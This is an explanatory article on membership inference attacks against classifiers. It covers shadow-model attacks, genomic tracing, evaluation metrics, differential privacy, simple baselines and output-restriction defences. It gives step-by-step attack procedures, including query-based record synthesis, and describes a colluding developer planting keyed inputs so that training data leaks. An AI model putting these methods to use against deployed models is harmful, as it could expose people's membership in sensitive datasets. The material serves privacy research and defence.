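# Shadow-Model and White-Box Membership Inference Attacks: What They Assume and How They Compare

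## What is a membership inference attack, and how is its success measured?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker has the record and some access to the trained model, but cannot see the training data. A record that was in the data is a *member*, one that was not is a *non-member*, and the model under attack is the *target model*. Two attacks set the pattern for most later research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016; conference version 2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained imitations of the target, called shadow models, to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. In 2019, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr developed an attack that also uses the target's internal workings.

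One of the models that Shokri and colleagues attacked was trained on 10,000 hospital stays in Texas to predict a patient's main procedure. Suppose an employer has a copy of one patient's record and can query a similar model. If the developers trained it on all kinds of patients, a successful attack reveals only that this patient's stay was in the training data. If they trained it only on people with a certain disease, for example to choose drug doses, the same attack reveals that the patient has the disease, even if the employer's copy of the record contains no diagnosis. A successful attack shows that the person met the criteria for inclusion in the training data.

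Membership inference covers only part of what a model might reveal about people. If a model links visible traits to a genetic disease, anyone can use it to draw conclusions about everyone with those traits, including people whose data the developers never held. Shokri and colleagues set that kind of inference aside because no useful model can prevent it. They asked what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else.

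### From pooled genomes to trained models

The idea came from genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to tell whether one person's DNA was in a sample that mixed the DNA of many. They looked at positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. A person has two copies of each position, so the frequency of a given variant in that person, Y, is 0, 0.5 or 1. The method compares Y with the variant's frequency in the mixture, M, and in a reference population of similar ancestry, Pop:

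D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

If the person is in the mixture, their DNA has pulled M slightly towards Y, so D tends to be positive. Suppose the variant has frequency 0.40 in the population, and someone with two copies joins 99 others who match the population exactly. M rises to 0.406 and D is 0.006. Chance variation among the other 99 people would typically move M several times as far, so one position is very weak evidence. The method therefore averages D over hundreds of thousands of positions and tests whether the mean differs from zero. Averaging shrinks the chance variation because it goes in both directions, but preserves the contributor's effect because it always moves M towards Y.

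Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from people whose genotypes they knew. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified all the contributors with no false positives, including people who supplied well under 1% of the DNA. The test worked about as well with 50,000 genome positions as with 500,000.

The test also worked, in principle, on a table of variant frequencies, with no DNA in hand. Researchers had been publishing such tables from genome-wide association studies, which compare patients with healthy people to find variants linked to a disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust shut off public access to these tables (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009, *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*). Follow-up analyses discussed in that paper found that the test rarely raised a false alarm but could miss real participants, and that it depended on a well-matched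 reference population. The NIH reopened most of the tables in 2018. Green (2018) reported in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that the agency knew of nobody who had been matched to a study this way, except in the research showing that it was possible.

Computer scientists call attacks on published statistics *tracing attacks*. Shokri and colleagues considered their problem essentially the same, except that the attacker works from a model's outputs instead of a table of frequencies. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, credit Homer and colleagues with the concept and Shokri and colleagues with the first attacks on classification models.

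### What training leaves behind

A classification model takes a record and outputs a *prediction vector*, a list of probabilities, one for each class. The hospital model's vector has 100 entries, one per procedure, and the model predicts the procedure with the highest probability. The vector depends on the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it. A neural network may have millions of them.

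Training sets those numbers. The developer runs a batch of records with known labels through the model and computes the *loss* on each, a number for how badly the model predicted the true label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. The developer then computes the *gradient* of the loss, the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise it, and moves the parameters a small step the other way:

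new parameters = old parameters − η × (sum of the batch's gradients)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small constant. The developer repeats this many times over the whole training set. Shokri and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes for their image classifiers and up to 200 for a network that classified shoppers.

Each training step lowers the loss on members. The loss on non-members also falls, but only to the extent that the model learns patterns that hold for the whole population. A model that does much better on its training data than on new data from the same source has *overfitted*. A simple measure of overfitting is the *train-test gap*, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on unseen data. The hospital model was right on 66% of the stays it had trained on and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. Modern training methods narrow the gap but don't close it. In *Membership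 Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) used standard techniques against overfitting to train an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, and it still had a gap of 8 points.

### The membership game

To compare attacks, researchers need an agreed test. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote it as a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the experiment:

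1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
3. On one result, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The attacker receives the record with its true label, access to the model, the number n and a description of the population.
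5. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins if the guess matches the coin.

Without the model, the attacker can do no better than chance, because a randomly chosen member and a fresh draw come from the same population. Any success rate above 50% must therefore come from access to the model. The game guarantees this shared population, but experimenters have to ensure it themselves, or an attack could beat 50% without using the model.

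Versions of the game differ in small ways. Yeom and colleagues allow the fresh record to match a training record by chance, because excluding such matches would reward an attacker for knowing which records are common. Carlini and colleagues exclude these matches, which makes little practical difference when repeats are rare. In the *SoK* (2022) version, the attacker also receives the training algorithm.

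The games differ more in what stays fixed from round to round. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) distinguishes a game averaged over models and records from games with one fixed model, one fixed record, or the worst-case record and dataset. A hospital measuring how much its released model leaks needs the fixed-model game, while a patient asking about their own risk needs the fixed-record game. The two results can differ widely.

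### Black-box and white-box access

Step 4 does not specify what "access to the model" means. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send in records and see the outputs, which may be the whole prediction vector or just the predicted label. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the parameters and can run the model privately to obtain the *activations* (the intermediate numbers that each layer computes), the loss and the gradient for any record.

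A black-box attacker who sees the full prediction vector and knows the true label can compute the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the predicted probability of that label. Access to the parameters also lets the attacker compute the activations and the gradient.

### Scoring the guesses

Most attacks produce a score for each record, and the attacker then picks a cut-off. Suppose the score is the loss, and an attacker with 100 members and 100 non-members to judge finds the following (the counts are invented):

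| Loss on the record | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 10 |
| Middle | 50 | 30 |
| High | 20 | 60 |

Low loss suggests membership. A cautious attacker flags only the low-loss records as members, and a bolder one flags the middle group too.

| Measure | Definition | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | flagged members ÷ all members | 30/100 = 0.30 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
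| False-positive rate (FPR) | flagged non-members ÷ all non-members | 10/100 = 0.10 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Precision | flagged members ÷ all flagged records | 30/40 = 0.75 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | right guesses ÷ all guesses, with equal numbers of each kind | 120/200 = 0.60 | 140/200 = 0.70 |
| Membership advantage | TPR − FPR | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Yeom and colleagues introduced membership advantage, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

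The two attackers use the same scores, so it would be odd to call one attack better than the other. The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures an attack without choosing a cut-off. The curve plots TPR against FPR for every cut-off, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. For these scores it passes through (0, 0), (0.10, 0.30), (0.40, 0.80) and (1, 1), and the area beneath it is 0.015 + 0.165 + 0.540 = 0.72. The AUC is also the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

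Precision is the measure that carries over least well from one test set to another, because it depends on the share of members among the records tested. Shokri and colleagues tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, but the full Texas collection holds 67,330 stays, of which 10,000 trained the model. A bold attacker with the rates above who tested every stay would flag 8,000 members and some 22,900 non-members, and precision would fall from 67% to 26%. TPR and FPR would not change, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues prefer them. They argue for comparing attacks by their TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%.

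### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the standard formal protection against membership inference, comes from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of a 2006 paper. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, anyone who sees the output learns nearly the same things whether or not that person's record was in the data.

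Dwork and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that Alice smokes. A differentially private study may still show that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the attacker may conclude that Alice is at risk. But the attacker would have concluded the same if she had not taken part in the study.

Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker's advantage in the membership game is at most e^ε − 1 when training is ε-differentially private, using a variant of the definition in which one record replaces another. At ε = 0.1 this limit is about 0.105, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed about 55%. Above ε ≈ 0.69 the limit passes 1 and no longer constrains the attacker. Practitioners often use much larger values of ε to keep their results accurate. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency.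 A guarantee that loose rules out very little by itself, and NIST recommends that developers also measure leakage empirically, which they can do with membership inference, among other tools.

### The recurring test data

Four datasets turn up again and again in the experiments. Shokri and colleagues prepared the first two.

- **Purchase100** has 197,324 shoppers' records, each with 600 yes-or-no features for whether the person bought a given product. The 100 classes are shopping styles that the researchers made by clustering the records.
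- **Texas100** has 67,330 hospital stays from 2006 to 2009 with 6,170 yes-or-no features, and the task is to predict which of the 100 most frequent procedures the patient had.
- **CIFAR-10** has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog and truck. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, divides them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same format and split but 100 classes, so a model has only 500 training images per class to learn from, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

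Researchers use the CIFAR images because they are a familiar benchmark for image classifiers, but revealing that a picture of a frog was in a training set doesn't affect anyone's privacy. Of the four datasets, only Texas100 resembles the patient's case.

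## How does the shadow-model attack of 2017 work?

The attack by Shokri and colleagues uses an ordinary classifier to tell members from non-members by a model's predictions. Training that classifier directly on the hospital model's predictions would require a list of the model's members, and an attacker who had that list would not need the attack. The attacker instead trains shadow models, which imitate the target. Because the attacker chooses their training data, the attacker knows which records are members of each. The classifier learns from the shadow models how prediction vectors differ between members and non-members, and the attacker then applies it to the target's predictions.

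The method depends on the assumption that similar models trained on similar data show similar differences between their outputs on members and on non-members. Shokri and colleagues do not prove this, but they support it by showing that classifiers trained only on shadow models also worked on many of the targets they tried.

### The procedure

Suppose a model's owner has trained it on n records to sort inputs into c classes. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

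1. Collect labelled records in the same format as the target's training data and, as far as possible, from the same population.
2. Train k shadow models. For each one, draw n records at random as its training set and another n as its held-out set.
3. Run each shadow model on its own training set and mark the resulting prediction vectors "in". Run it on its held-out set and mark those vectors "out".
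4. Sort all the marked vectors into c piles by the true class of the record.
5. Train one attack classifier on each pile. It takes a prediction vector and outputs the probability that the vector belongs to an "in" record.
6. To test a record, query the target with it once and pass the prediction vector to the attack classifier for the record's true class.

To estimate the probability that a record x with true label y is a member of the training set, the attacker computes g_y(f(x)), where f is the target model and g_y is the attack classifier for class y.

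Step 2 is easy when the attacker knows the target's architecture and training algorithm, but commercial services hid both. Google Prediction API, one of the two services that Shokri and colleagues attacked, took a customer's dataset, offered no settings to adjust, and returned a model that the customer could only query. The attacker can still imitate such a model by uploading the shadow data to the same service, without learning what kind of model it trains. Google withdrew the service in April 2018, according to *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

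In the original experiments, no shadow model shared any data with the target. Shokri and colleagues call this the worst case for the attacker and expect the attack to do better if the datasets overlap. The shadow models could share data with each other, and on Purchase100 they had to. The target's training and test sets used 20,000 of the 197,324 records, leaving about 177,000. The twenty shadow models used 20,000 records each, or 400,000 in all, so each remaining record was used by more than two shadow models on average and could be "in" for one and "out" for another.

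The two sets in step 2 are the same size, so the attack classifier trains on equal numbers of "in" and "out" vectors. Its output is therefore a fair estimate of the probability of membership only when half the tested records are members. When fewer are members, the output is too high.

Steps 4 and 5 reduce the problem to sorting vectors into two groups, which almost any machine-learning method can do. Shokri and colleagues mostly used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They also built working attack classifiers with Google's service, which they had used for the target and shadow models too. Researchers still use the shadow-model attack as a baseline. For example, *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) compares it with a different attack that exploits a device's power consumption.

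### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. A target sorts shoppers into three styles, A, B and C. The attacker has six records, two of each style, and trains two shadow models. The first trains on records 1, 3 and 5 and holds out records 2, 4 and 6. The second does the reverse. After step 4 the attacker has three piles of four vectors:

| True class | Record | Shadow model | Prediction vector (A, B, C) | Mark |
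|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | first | (0.82, 0.10, 0.08) | in |
| A | 2 | first | (0.48, 0.40, 0.12) | out |
| A | 1 | second | (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) | out |
| A | 2 | second | (0.76, 0.15, 0.09) | in |
| B | 3 | first | (0.04, 0.93, 0.03) | in |
| B | 4 | first | (0.21, 0.66, 0.13) | out |
| B | 3 | second | (0.22, 0.70, 0.08) | out |
| B | 4 | second | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | in |
| C | 5 | first | (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | in |
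| C | 6 | first | (0.06, 0.05, 0.89) | out |
| C | 5 | second | (0.04, 0.05, 0.91) | out |
| C | 6 | second | (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) | in |

A real attack classifier would be a neural network that uses every number in the vector, but in this example a cut-off on the probability of the true class is enough. Setting the cut-off halfway between the lowest "in" value and the highest "out" value gives about 0.66 for class A, 0.80 for class B and 0.94 for class C.

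The attacker now queries the target with four new records:

| True class | Target's prediction vector | Probability of true class | Cut-off | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.12, 0.08) | 0.80 | 0.66 | member |
| C | (0.08, 0.12, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.94 | non-member |
| B | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.90 | 0.80 | member |
| A | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.66 | non-member |

### Why the attack uses the true label

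The last two records in the toy example have the same prediction vector, but the target model is confidently right about one and confidently wrong about the other. Training raises the probability of the true label, so the correctly classified record looks like a member and the misclassified one does not. An attacker needs the true labels to tell them apart.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, make the same point about prediction entropy, which measures how widely a vector spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability, even if that class is wrong. They modified the measure so that confident mistakes score high, and the modified version beat the original in all their comparisons.

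The first two records in the example show why each class needs its own classifier. Both have a probability of 0.80 for the true class, which is high for class A but low for class C, where even non-members get about 0.9. The best single cut-off misclassifies two of the twelve shadow vectors, both in class C. Real classes differ in the same way because some are easier to recognise and some have more training data. Song and Mittal measured the effect with an attack that, like the toy classifiers, uses only the probability of the true class. Against a Texas100 model, its accuracy was 64.7% with one cut-off for all classes and 67.8% with a separate cut-off for each class.

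The drawback of splitting the data is that each classifier trains on only a fraction of the vectors. A later version by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, which Song and Mittal describe, trains one classifier on all the vectors and gives it the true label as an additional input. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, regard a similar single-classifier design as essentially equivalent to the original, because the classifier can still adapt to the class.

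Salem and colleagues went further and dropped the label, pointing out that an attacker may not know it, for instance in a biomedical setting. They use one attack classifier for all classes and give it only the three largest probabilities in the vector, in descending order. The evidence on whether this makes the attack less accurate is mixed. When Li and colleagues ran both designs, the original had a higher balanced accuracy on Texas100 (66.1% against 60.8%) but a slightly lower one on Purchase100 (60.6% against 62.5%).

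### What more shadow models add

Every extra shadow model gives the attack classifiers another 2n marked vectors. The original experiments used the following numbers of shadow models. The last two columns follow from the set sizes, assuming classes of equal size:

| Dataset | Training records per model (n) | Shadow models (k) | Marked vectors (2nk) | Vectors per attack classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
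| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,520 | 100 | 2,104,000 | 21,040 |
| Purchase100 | 10,000 | 20 | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Texas100 | 10,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 2,000 |

The CIFAR experiments used several training-set sizes, and the table shows one for each dataset. With a single shadow model, each Texas100 classifier would learn from about 200 vectors, each with 100 entries. Shokri and colleagues state that more shadow models make the attack more accurate but take more computation.

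Salem and colleagues found little support for the first claim. They varied the number of shadow models from one to ten on four classification tasks, including Purchase100, and saw no significant difference in precision or recall. On CIFAR-100, one shadow model and one attack classifier reached 0.95 precision and 0.95 recall. Ten shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, set up as in the original code, reached 0.95 precision and 0.94 recall.

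Their set-up helps to explain the result. They gave the attacker half of each dataset, so a single Purchase100 shadow model had about 49,000 training records and as many held-out ones. That provided one attack classifier with nearly 100,000 vectors marked "in" or "out", far more than any of the original Purchase100 classifiers had. Once a classifier has enough examples to find the boundary between the two, more examples add little. An attacker with much less data might still gain from extra shadow models.

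Extra shadow models can also add variety. Models trained on different random subsets give somewhat different predictions on the same record, and a classifier that has learned from only one model may pick up patterns specific to it. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, studied what makes a collection of shadow models useful. The models should behave like the target, differ from one another and train on different subsets. The attack was weaker when several models shared a training set than when each had its own. Copies made by randomly deleting some of a trained model's parameters take less compute, but they helped less than independently trained models.

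Bai and colleagues ran these tests with the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, which judges each record separately and so gets only one observation of it from each shadow model. Such attacks need many more shadow models than the 2017 attack, which pools the vectors of thousands of records. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), simple record-by-record attacks stopped improving at about 32 shadow models, while more elaborate ones kept improving.

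Training a shadow model takes about as much computation as training the target if the two have the same architecture and the same amount of data. The CIFAR attacker trains 100 of them and so does roughly 100 times as much computation as the model's owner. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, count any attack that needs two or more additional models as high-cost, which includes all the original experiments. An attack with only one shadow model would count as moderate-cost. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes a shift from trained attack classifiers to statistical tests that still rely on shadow models.

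### Where the shadow data comes from

All of this requires labelled records like the target's. Shokri and colleagues considered three sources.

The first source of shadow data is real records. In most of the paper's experiments, the attacker has records from the same population as the target's training data, but not the same records. Since a real attacker's data may be a poorer match, the paper also tests the attack with noisy shadow data. This test uses check-ins by Bangkok users of the social network Foursquare, with 446 yes-or-no features for the areas and kinds of place each user had visited. When 10% or 20% of the features in the shadow data were randomised, the attack still did better than guessing.

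The second source is summary statistics. An attacker who has no individual records may still know how common each feature is, for example that 12% of shoppers bought a certain product. The attacker can then make up shoppers by giving each one that product with a probability of 12% and assigning every other product in the same way, at its own rate. Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 artificial purchase records like this and trained 20 shadow models on them. Each product is as common among the artificial shoppers as among real ones, but the links between products disappear, such as a tendency for people who buy nappies to also buy baby food.

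With either of these sources, the attacker queries the target only once for each record under test. The third source, the target itself, requires many more queries but suits an attacker who knows only the format of the records.

### Synthesising records by querying the target

The idea is that a record which the target places confidently in a class is probably similar to the training records of that class. The attacker therefore searches for such records by *hill climbing*, which means changing a record a little at a time and keeping the changes that raise the target's confidence. To make one record for a chosen class, with the settings that Shokri and colleagues used for the 600 purchase features, the attacker follows these steps:

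1. Start with a random record, in effect a coin flip for each feature. Set the best probability so far to 0 and the step size k to 128.
2. Query the target with the record and read off p, the probability it gives to the chosen class.
3. If p is at least as high as the best so far, accept the record. If p is also above 0.2 and the chosen class has the highest probability in the vector, stop with probability p and add the record to the shadow data. Otherwise keep the record as the new best and continue.
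4. If p is lower than the best so far, reject the record. After 10 rejections in a row, halve k, but never go below 4.
5. Copy the best record, flip k of its features chosen at random, and return to step 2. Give up after a fixed number of rounds.

The step size k starts at 128 because a random record is usually far from any record the target classifies with confidence. Later, flipping 128 of the 600 features would almost always make a good record worse, so the search halves k repeatedly until it reaches 4. The random stop in step 3 makes records with a higher p more likely to enter the shadow data. A record with p = 0.25 has a one-in-four chance of being the final one; otherwise, the search continues from it.

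The threshold of 0.2 is 20 times the 0.01 that each class would get from an even split among 100 classes. The finished records had an average probability of 0.24. Each took 156 queries on average, so making 30,000 records took about 4.7 million queries. Shokri and colleagues trained eight shadow models on these records. Salem and colleagues object that this is expensive when a service charges for each query, and that so much traffic might alert the provider, who could block the attacker before the search is finished.

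The search works only if the attacker can find confidently classified inputs in a reasonable number of steps. With 600 yes-or-no features, any combination is a valid record, and a few flips can noticeably change the target's answer. A photograph has far more values, and almost all combinations of them look like static. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail on high-resolution images when the classification task is complex. In principle, the search can handle other kinds of features by drawing new values for them, but Salem and colleagues report that it is efficient enough only for yes-or-no data. *Synthetic is all you need* (2023) likewise notes that the experiments showed the search working only for yes-or-no records.

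Rare classes are a second weak point. Some purchase classes had fewer than 30 of the target's 10,000 training records. The target seldom predicted those classes with high confidence, so the search had little to guide it, and the attack did badly on them. Any shadow-model attack has trouble when the attacker lacks examples of a class. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) reports that even recent attacks raise many false alarms on a class missing from the shadow data. The shadow models give that class no probability, so almost any probability from the target looks like a sign of membership.

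### Does the attack classifier only spot confident predictions?

One objection to the synthesis method is that it produces only records that the target classifies with high confidence. An attack classifier trained on these records might learn to treat high confidence as a sign of membership, and it would then flag every easy record.

Shokri and colleagues reply that the synthetic records go into both groups. The attacker divides them at random, trains a shadow model on one part and holds out the other. The target was confident about both parts, so the only systematic difference between "in" and "out" records is that the shadow model trained on the "in" records. The attack classifier therefore has to learn how training changes the prediction for a record that would have scored well anyway. In class C of the toy example, non-members get about 0.9, and the classifier still marks them "out" because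 members get 0.97 or more.

When the shadow data is real, the random split also ensures that the classifier learns an effect of training rather than an accidental difference between the two sets of records.

But the reply does not show that the classifier uses anything other than confidence. Li and colleagues found that the probability of the true label was the most useful signal in the prediction vector, and that adding the rest of the vector did not improve the attack. This suggests that the classifier mostly judges whether the target is more confident than usual for the class. That judgement fails on records that are unusually easy for their class. If the target gives 0.80 to a very typical class A shopper who was not in the training data, the toy attacker will call that shopper a member.

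## How well did the 2017 attack do, and do simpler rules match it?

Shokri and colleagues attacked models trained with Google Prediction API, models trained with Amazon ML, and neural networks they trained on their own machines. Unlike Google, Amazon let customers adjust the maximum number of passes over the data and the strength of *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting.

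The attack's precision and recall were measured on equal numbers of members and non-members. Recall was close to 1 in most experiments, so most of the attack's mistakes were false alarms.

### Commercial and local targets

The best-known results come from the 100-class purchase task, with 10,000 training records:

| Target | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on unseen data | Median precision of the attack |
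|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.94 |
| Amazon, default (10 passes) | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, 100 passes, stronger regularisation | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.84 |

In their introduction, Shokri and colleagues call the 94% for Google and the 74% for Amazon "median accuracy", but these are median precisions over the 100 classes. If the attack has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 1 on a class, then in a test on 100 members and 100 non-members it flags all the members and about 35 of the non-members. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 82%.

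The Google model leaked the most, although it was the most accurate of the three on unseen data and had the smallest train-test gap (34 points, against 47 and 50). Shokri and colleagues concluded that leakage depends on the type of model as well as on overfitting.

The attack barely beat guessing on two tasks. Its precision was 0.517 on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and 0.503 on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Adult model was almost exactly as accurate on unseen records as on its training data. It also had only two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the attacker saw only one informative number per record.

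Shokri and colleagues had Google train models to sort shoppers into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 styles, and the attack's precision rose from 0.505 with two classes to 0.935 with 100. They explain that a model with more classes has to store more about its training data and gives the attacker more outputs to use. But more classes also meant fewer training records in each, because every model was trained on 10,000 records.

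The image experiments partly separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of training images per class. The attack's median precision was 0.78 against a CIFAR-10 model with 250 training images per class and 0.98 against a CIFAR-100 model with about 200 per class. The CIFAR-100 models also overfitted more, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

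Against Google's hospital model, the attack's overall precision was 0.657, but it was above 0.7 for half of the 100 procedures and above 0.85 for more than 20.

### The correctness rule

A much simpler attack, the *correctness rule*, gives a baseline for these figures. It classifies a record as a member if the model labels it correctly. The attacker needs the record's true label and the model's predicted label, and trains nothing.

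Let a be the model's accuracy on its training data and b its accuracy on unseen data. The rule flags a share a of the members and a share b of the non-members, so its true-positive rate is a and its false-positive rate is b. With equal numbers of members and non-members:

balanced accuracy = (a + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

precision = a / (a + b)

The rule's membership advantage is therefore a − b, the train-test gap. Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version. If a model's loss never exceeds B, an attacker who answers "non-member" with probability loss/B has an advantage equal to the average train-test gap in loss divided by B. When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this attacker follows the correctness rule.

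The formula needs only the two accuracies, so it can be applied to the Google-trained models of the 2017 paper:

| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision of the correctness rule | Precision of the 2017 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| MNIST | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Purchase, 2 classes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Purchase, 10 classes | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.536 | 0.550 |
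| Purchase, 20 classes | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.564 | 0.657 |
| Location check-ins, 30 classes | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Purchase, 50 classes | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.860 |
| Purchase, 100 classes | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.603 | 0.935 |

In the first five rows, the attack's precision is at most three points above the correctness rule's, so an attacker who had trained 20 or 50 shadow models for those tasks would have gained almost nothing from them. The difference is moderate for the hospital and location models and very large for the purchase models with 50 and 100 classes. On the 100-class purchase model, the attack's precision and its recall of 0.994 imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members, while the correctness rule would have flagged 66%.

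The rule also doesn't explain why Google's model leaked more than Amazon's. Its precision would be about 0.67 on either Amazon model and 0.60 on the Google model, the reverse of the order Shokri and colleagues measured. Their attack used only the label and the predicted probabilities, so Google's probabilities must have revealed a good deal more about membership.

### Restricting the output

If the probabilities reveal membership, an obvious defence is to publish fewer of them. Shokri and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on neural networks of their own:

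| Defence | Purchase: test accuracy | Purchase: attack accuracy | Texas: test accuracy | Texas: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Only the three largest probabilities | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Only the largest probability | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Temperature 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
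| Predicted label only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| L2 regularisation, λ = 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| L2 regularisation, λ = 0.01 (Purchase) or 0.005 (Texas) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

*Temperature* is the number t in the network's last step, which turns each class's raw score z into a probability proportional to e^(z/t). A larger t makes the probabilities more even without changing which class is most likely.

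Trimming the probability vector and rounding its entries hardly weakened the attack. The largest probability is usually the true label's, which Li and colleagues later found to be the most useful number in the vector. Even one decimal place is often enough to show a difference, such as 1.0 versus 0.7.

Withholding every probability weakened the attack much more, but the attacker still did better than guessing. On the purchase data, the label-only attack had an accuracy of 0.66, a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.99. The correctness rule would give these same figures. If the model was right on 99% of its training records and 66% of the others, the rule would have an accuracy of 0.665, a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.99.

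On the hospital data, the label-only attack did somewhat better than the correctness rule could. It reached an accuracy of 0.73 and a precision of 0.67 on a model with 55% test accuracy. Even if that model had classified every training record correctly, the rule's precision would be only 0.645. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the attack did better because the model assigns members and non-members to different wrong classes. An attack classifier can learn such a pattern, while the correctness rule treats all wrong labels alike.

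Regularisation reduces the overfitting itself. At moderate strength, it raised the purchase model's accuracy on unseen data from 66% to 72% and cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%. At the strongest settings, the attack was close to guessing, but the hospital model's accuracy fell from 55% to 35%.

### A cut-off on the loss

The correctness rule cannot distinguish a record that the model labels correctly with 99% confidence from one that it gets right with 40%. Yeom and colleagues proposed a rule that can. It calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is below the average loss on the training data, L:

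member if loss(x, y) < L

With cross-entropy loss, this rule is a cut-off on p_y, the probability the model gives the true label, because −log p_y < L means the same as p_y > e^(−L). If the average training loss L is 0.05, the attacker flags every record whose true label gets a probability above about 0.95. The attacker makes one query per record and needs to know L, which developers often publish with a model.

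Yeom and colleagues set their results beside the published figures of the 2017 attack. Recall was above 0.99 for both.

| Data | Precision of the loss cut-off | Precision of the 2017 attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

Yeom and colleagues describe their precision as only slightly lower than the 2017 attack's, which is fair for the first two datasets but understates the gap on the third, CIFAR-100. There, a precision of 0.874 means that the cut-off flagged about 14% of non-members, while the 2017 attack flagged at most about 1%. The comparison is also inexact because they trained their own target networks instead of attacking the original ones.

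An attacker who doesn't know L can choose a cut-off in other ways. Jebreel and colleagues describe an attack that needs neither true labels nor shadow models. The attacker queries the target with random or synthetic inputs to represent non-members, then sets the cut-off so that, for example, only the most confident 10% of those predictions exceed it.

Yeom and colleagues also showed that a model can leak without overfitting. In their construction, a developer colluding with the attacker uses secret keys to generate a few meaningless inputs for each training record, labels these inputs pseudo-randomly and adds them to the training data. An attacker with the keys can generate the same inputs for any record and check whether the model returns the expected labels. With three keys, the membership advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100, in all but the smallest networks.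 The models lost between 1.4 and 4.7 points of accuracy.

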